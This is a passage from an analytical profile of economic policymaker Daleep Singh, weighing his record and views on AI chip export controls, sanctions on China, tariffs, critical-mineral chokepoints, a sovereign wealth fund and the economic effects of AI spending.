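The rule does poorly on coordination with both allies and companies. The White House said it had consulted allies, industry and members of Congress for ten months, but most partners did not become participants. The rule put India, Israel and many NATO members under a cap, and the agreements that would have raised it were still to be negotiated.

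Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret and called it a "200+ page regulatory morass", although the published version ran to 168 pages. Breaking Defense (2025) took the discrepancy as a sign that Nvidia had seen a different version. If so, some of the company's criticism may not apply to the published rule, but the discrepancy also suggests that a company central to the rule had not seen the final text.

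The December controls on chipmaking tools did better because Japan and the Netherlands had reluctantly adopted their own. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a critique of the diffusion rule from the think tank ITIF, praises that cooperation. It also argues that controlling tools is better than controlling chips, because tools are the "fishing rod" and chips are the fish.

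It is harder to judge whether the rule was well calibrated, which means weighing its force against its likely effect and side effects. The rule's first purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, and that problem was real. CSIS cites reporting on at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. The exemption for small orders also covered most universities and hospitals, so the "120 countries" figure overstates how many buyers the caps would have affected.

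The caps were tight, though, for countries with larger ambitions. A leading AI data centre at the end of 2024 could hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, so the basic national allowance would have filled half of one. These countries' plans therefore depended heavily on how quickly American officials approved trusted companies, and the Carnegie Endowment commentary warned that poor administration could cause long delays.

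The main dispute was over whether China could supply the customers that the United States turned away. ITIF thought it could, because analysts expected Huawei's next chips to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost, and countries facing American caps would have a reason to buy them. Administration officials replied that Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and that Chinese companies could not meet demand at home. The officials had the better evidence for early 2025, since ITIF's figures covered how good the chips were, not how many China could export. But their case would weaken as Chinese production grew, and the caps were to run through 2027.

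The rule's defenders cared more about keeping computing power out of China's reach. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to ensure that any changes to the rule limited China's access more effectively. Both sides had commercial interests, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them.

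The rule was a defensible response to smuggling, but "narrow and targeted" does not describe it well. It set terms for nearly every country and gave many friendly ones the kind of grievance that Singh thinks drives countries to look for alternatives to American technology. Horowitz told The Wire China that selling more chips abroad makes it more likely that some reach China, while selling fewer leaves a gap that Chinese companies could fill.

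### Why he sees no knockout blow against China

In 2022 Singh said that no country was too big to sanction. Asked in January 2025 whether he still believed it, he answered "absolutely", but added that a government should understand the consequences first. China has an economy ten times the size of Russia's, $3 trillion in foreign reserves and several times that in domestic savings. It also lends and invests widely in developing countries, which gives it influence over governments that the United States would want on its side.

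This is compatible with his view that sanctions cannot decisively defeat China at an acceptable economic cost. The United States can hurt China with sanctions, but China can absorb a great deal of damage and retaliate. CNAS (2026) adds that countries willing to sanction Russia, such as Germany and Singapore, might not join in against China. Singh concluded that Western governments should do their best to avoid such a conflict.

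China's ability to retaliate comes from its chokepoints. Singh said it controls 60 to 90 percent of the processing of battery minerals such as cobalt, graphite, lithium and manganese. He also listed medical equipment, solar panels and older-generation chips as chokepoints. He said China had already used economic pressure against Lithuania, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

American policy on older-generation chips contains a tension that Singh did not discuss. The chip controls deliberately let American companies keep selling China equipment for less advanced chips, to limit the companies' losses. That equipment helps China expand in the products Singh described as a chokepoint. CXMT, for example, nearly tripled its output of memory chips between 2022 and 2024, according to a trade report that CSIS cites. Tighter controls on the equipment might have slowed the expansion, but Western toolmakers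 would have lost some of their largest orders.

### De-risking and tariffs

Singh's answer to these dependencies was de-risking, which means relying less on a rival for critical goods without ending trade with it. At the Atlantic Council forum in September 2024, he described a plan for the United States and its allies to invest in their own industries and open their markets to countries that followed the same rules. They would also protect those investments from Chinese competition with tariffs, which he called "the regrettable bit".

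Singh based his argument for tariffs on his view that China's success in industries such as electric cars, batteries and chips came largely from state support. He told CSIS that Chinese subsidies were three to nine times as large as those in rich countries, and that 99 percent of listed Chinese companies received them directly. He said that Americans should welcome China's success if it had come from innovation. He also pointed to idle factory capacity, falling prices and the highest share of loss-making industrial companies in 25 years.

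Those last signs show that Chinese factories were making more than they could sell at a profit, but not how much of the surplus came from subsidies and how much from weak spending at home after the property slump, which Singh also mentioned. A tariff protects American factories in either case, but it need not be permanent if the goods are cheap because of a temporary slump.

### Public investment

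Singh's role is much better documented on investment than on chips. In April 2024 he floated a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, as a "moonshot idea". Wingrove (2024) reported in *Biden's national security staff have been working on a sovereign wealth fund* that by September Singh and Sullivan had been working on one for months, and called Singh one of the project's architects. Aides wanted the fund to support shipbuilding, nuclear fusion, geothermal energy and quantum cryptography, and to help companies that compete with Chinese firms.

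He reasoned that private investors avoid projects that need a lot of money up front and take many years to pay off, when software offers quicker returns. That leaves too little money for mines, port cranes and factories for older chips, even when they matter to national security. He told the Atlantic Council that existing agencies could not fill the gap. The Development Finance Corporation, the government's main overseas investment agency, faces tight limits on investing in better-off countries, which rules out about three quarters of Latin America and the Indo-Pacific. The Export-Import Bank exists to promote American exports, which may not be the same as securing supplies of materials such as lithium.

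He also proposed a strategic resilience reserve, modelled on the country's oil reserve, to hold critical minerals and specialised technological inputs. It could store the materials or buy contracts for future delivery. A separate lending authority could make bridge loans to, for example, an otherwise sound Australian lithium producer that was short of cash because Chinese oversupply had pushed prices down.

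The reserve is the stronger idea, because a stockpile gives a country time to find other suppliers if China stops selling. The bridge loans resemble a central bank's emergency lending, which Singh had helped run at the New York Fed. The loans depend on the trouble being temporary, as a bank panic usually is. But Singh himself said that Chinese overproduction could last for years, and a mine that cannot make money at the prevailing price needs a subsidy more than a loan.

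Even some Democrats were sceptical of the wealth fund. Responding to a similar proposal from Donald Trump, Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, said such funds suit countries with oil money to save, not one with large trade and budget deficits. Jared Bernstein, Biden's chief economist, said he would be "very wary" of the idea. Other critics told Wingrove that presidents could use a fund for political projects. The fund would have needed an act of Congress, and in September 2024 the White House had not yet approached lawmakers. Four days before leaving office, Singh was still saying the country ought to create a public investment authority.

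## What has he said about tariffs, export controls and technology policy since leaving office?

Singh has worked since April 2025 at PGIM, which manages $1.5 trillion and is one of the world's largest bond investors. He leads the work on its economic outlook, according to PGIM's profile. He also hosts the firm's podcast, *The Outthinking Investor*, whose guests in 2026 included Jake Sullivan, Edward Fishman and Mike Schmidt, the former director of the government office that ran the American chip subsidies.

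At a conference in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, Singh said that rivalry between great powers had brought back an "old normal" of conflict and economic shocks. He added that economic security was "now an asset class and a generational opportunity", in the words of the published summary, *The Five Forces of The Old Normal* (Singh, 2025). His job gives him a commercial interest in such forecasts, because investors who believe them have a reason to pay for geopolitical advice, which PGIM sells. But he was already making much the same argument about economic conflict when he was in government.

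### Tariffs

President Trump raised tariffs on most of the world in the spring of 2025. In his July *Foreign Affairs* essay, Singh wrote that no administration in modern history had attempted tariffs so quickly or so broadly. He feared a cycle in which every foreign policy dispute would set off another tariff, sanction or export control, with no clear way to stop. He objected that the United States had no rules for using tariffs, but he did not reject them altogether. In office he had defended tariffs on subsidised Chinese goods.

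Trump's case for tariffs rests on leverage. As the journal American Affairs explains, a country that sells the United States much more than it buys has more to lose from a tariff war, so Washington can keep escalating until the other side concedes. Singh accepts part of this, since his essay lists American consumer demand among the strengths officials could use against a rival's weak points. But he wants officials to count the rival's leverage too, and the size of a trade deficit doesn't show who controls the chokepoints.

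He also sees tariffs as a cost to Americans. In PGIM's *Rethinking Risk and Global Power with Jake Sullivan* (10 February 2026), he asked Sullivan how the country could pursue its security goals without "de facto taxing American households". Sullivan recommended narrow tariffs on strategic industries instead of tariffs on everything. Singh summed this up as limiting punitive tools while doing more to improve life at home.

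Later that month, the Supreme Court struck down a broad set of tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The administration moved to replace them with a 15 percent tariff on all imports, under a law that allowed it for only 150 days. PGIM's *Tariff Turbulence* (2026), a summary of a panel with Singh and three colleagues, predicted a small net effect, with slightly faster growth, less pressure on prices and more room for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. PGIM did not attribute remarks to individual panelists, so the prediction is the firm's and not necessarily Singh's. Inflation picked up again that year, but a war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, so the rise doesn't show that PGIM was wrong about tariffs.

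Singh made a more specific forecast in PGIM's outlook of late November 2026, which the Dutch investment site Analist.nl covered in *PGIM macro-outlook* (2026). He put the average American tariff at about 10 percent and expected the administration to push it towards 15 percent, because Congress might be deadlocked in 2027, which would lead Trump to rely more on executive orders. It is too early to check this forecast. The main risk to it is the courts, since the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down were also imposed by executive order.

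### China's mineral controls

China responded to the 2025 tariffs by restricting minerals, including some rare earths, which are metals used in the magnets of electric motors and fighter jets. In his essay, Singh described such restrictions as part of a longer strategy in which China was investing to dominate important technologies while tightening its control over the materials other countries need to make them, such as rare earths, gallium and germanium. He thought China wanted both to secure its technological advantage and to make the world more dependent on its factories.

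Singh has said little about the most serious confrontation, which began when China announced much wider export controls on 9 October 2025. Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce within weeks. According to Gareth Colesmith, head of macro research at the asset manager Insight Investment, China paused the new controls and promised to resume buying soybeans. The United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and paused its "Affiliates Rule", which had extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

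So the United States shelved an export control partly to keep minerals flowing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country with the trade deficit has more leverage. The simulations Singh proposes are meant to warn officials of such an outcome before they act. He has not publicly applied them to this case, and he did not take up the subject of rare earths when Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, raised it on his podcast.

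### Selling Nvidia chips to China

The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Officials said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries subject to its caps. Singh does not appear to have commented on the withdrawal. He has said much more about chip sales to China, on which the administration reversed its position.

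In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China under the earlier rules. That summer the administration agreed to allow sales of both chips again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has several times the H20's processing power, for 25 percent of the revenue.

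The newest chips remained restricted. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department told exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences for them. Reuters reported in *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* (South China Morning Post) that the department was closing a possible loophole it had created a year earlier. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Quartz (2026) that it was only clarifying a requirement from 2023.

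Singh opposes the H200 sales. He told Sullivan that the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" had become more like a "toll drawbridge", with access to America's best technology for sale. He acknowledged the argument that the sales could tie China to American technology and give Nvidia more money to innovate, but gave three reasons to doubt it.

The first is that Nvidia can prosper without China. Singh said China's share of the company's revenue had fallen from 25 percent to about 5 percent while its total revenue "exploded". This is good evidence that the controls did not cripple Nvidia, although the company might have earned more without them.

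His second reason is that advanced chips are scarce. If Nvidia can't make enough for everyone, selling to China puts Chinese buyers ahead of American ones. He was puzzled that the big American cloud companies had not objected more loudly. The argument holds only to the extent that H200s use factory capacity or memory that could otherwise go into chips for American customers, and Singh did not say how much they use.

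The third is that China will not let itself become dependent. In *From Iran to China*, a conversation with Campbell that PGIM published on 24 March 2026, Singh called lock-in "a fantasy" and said Beijing had ordered state-owned companies to remove all American chips by 2027. In February he had described the orders differently, as covering critical infrastructure "as soon as possible". Either way, many of China's leading AI developers are private companies, so these orders would not necessarily stop them from using Nvidia chips.

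Beijing would have less need to issue the orders if Chinese companies preferred domestic chips, so supporters of the sales are probably right that Chinese demand for Nvidia's products is strong. Singh argues that the government can override that demand once Chinese suppliers catch up. If so, the sales would give China computing power when it is short of it, in return for a dependence on Nvidia that Beijing can end when it chooses.

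According to Sullivan, the leading advocates of the sales were Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the wider disagreement. Some people want to remove controls to make American firms more competitive and perhaps make China more reliant on them. Some also argue that controls push China to develop its own chips. Others reply that sales fill gaps in China's supply and that China was already pursuing self-reliance. Neither side can easily show how much faster or slower Huawei would have progressed under a different policy.

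In his conversation with Singh, Campbell also credited "Daleep and company" with working on how to think about America's leading technologies in AI and chipmaking. This supports the view that Singh contributed to the analysis behind the Biden administration's chip controls, but Campbell is a friend who was praising his host, and he did not name a decision that Singh had shaped.

### Government stakes in companies

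The second Trump administration has bought shares in companies it considers important to national security. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* counted $10 billion in federal commitments to such deals, most of it for the chipmaker Intel.

Singh thinks the government should sometimes own shares in companies. *Evaluating a new tool*, an analysis by the economic policy think tank Employ America, quotes his test for when. The projects should be expensive and take ten years or more to earn a commercial return, like those he had in mind for the wealth fund. They should also carry risks that the government understands better than private investors do, such as geopolitical or regulatory ones. The companies should need equity because they don't yet have the cash flow to repay a loan.

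Intel only partly fits that description. Its new factories are expensive, slow to earn a return and exposed to geopolitics, but it is an established company with large sales and access to bond markets. The government also paid for its stake mostly with grants it had already promised Intel, so the deal added little new money. Singh stated his test in general terms and did not apply it to Intel in the quoted passage.

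He would still rather have a permanent fund than a series of separate deals. In his essay, he added the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital to the agencies he considers too limited for the job. The office was created in 2022 and can offer only loans and guarantees for narrowly defined projects. His model for the fund is the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender that helped finance American arms production in the Second World War.

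Singh acknowledged to Sullivan that critics fear both parties would use the fund as a "political piggy bank". Sullivan proposed a public board with some independence and a requirement that private investors also put in money. Singh has said the fund should be free from the political cycle but democratically accountable. That is difficult to arrange, because giving the fund's managers more freedom from politicians leaves an elected government with less control over what counts as strategic.

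The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* makes a similar criticism of the current deals. It accepts that government stakes could help secure defence supplies, but warns of favouritism and waste because the administration has no clear rules on what qualifies or on conflicts of interest. Singh's test would answer part of this criticism by limiting which companies qualify, but an official could still choose a friend's company from among them.

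### AI investment and its effects

Singh expects AI to produce a productivity boom after a period of job losses. In a December 2025 interview in Abu Dhabi, he said the backlash against AI would come from white-collar workers (Cranny, 2025, *AI backlash could shape US election in 2028*). He expected politicians in both parties to respond by trying to slow or restrict the use of AI. He also wondered whether politicians facing voters in 2028 would keep removing the regulations that technology companies dislike. He did not say how many jobs AI would displace or how long the disruption would last.

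At the same conference he said that only the nineteenth-century railway boom had been larger than the current surge in AI spending, presumably relative to the size of the economy. By November 2026 he was calling the returns on that spending highly uncertain. This is consistent with his forecast of a productivity boom, because AI could benefit its users more than its investors, just as railways transformed the American economy while many of the companies that built them went bankrupt.

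He also expects AI to make energy a bigger source of conflict. In his Abu Dhabi talk, he said that AI, electrification and a growing global middle class would raise energy demand much faster than supply. He predicted chronic shortages that would give countries more opportunities to use mineral processing and oil shipping routes as chokepoints. The Iran war soon disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which supports his warning about shipping routes, although AI's demand for power did not cause that disruption.

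His most easily checked forecast from that week was for the American economy in 2026. He told Cranny that the danger was overheating, not recession. He expected growth of about 1.8 percent and saw a risk that inflation would rise back above 3 percent. He attributed the danger to low interest rates, government borrowing, tariffs, a tightening labour market and spending on AI. Growth of 1.8 percent is close to the economy's long-run pace, so overheating at that rate would mean that capacity was growing unusually slowly.

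The full-year figures will not come out until early 2027. Singh was right to worry about inflation, which was again a problem for the Federal Reserve by mid-2026. But he did not list the oil shock among the causes, so the rise in prices is weak evidence for his theory that AI spending and loose economic policy would overheat the economy.
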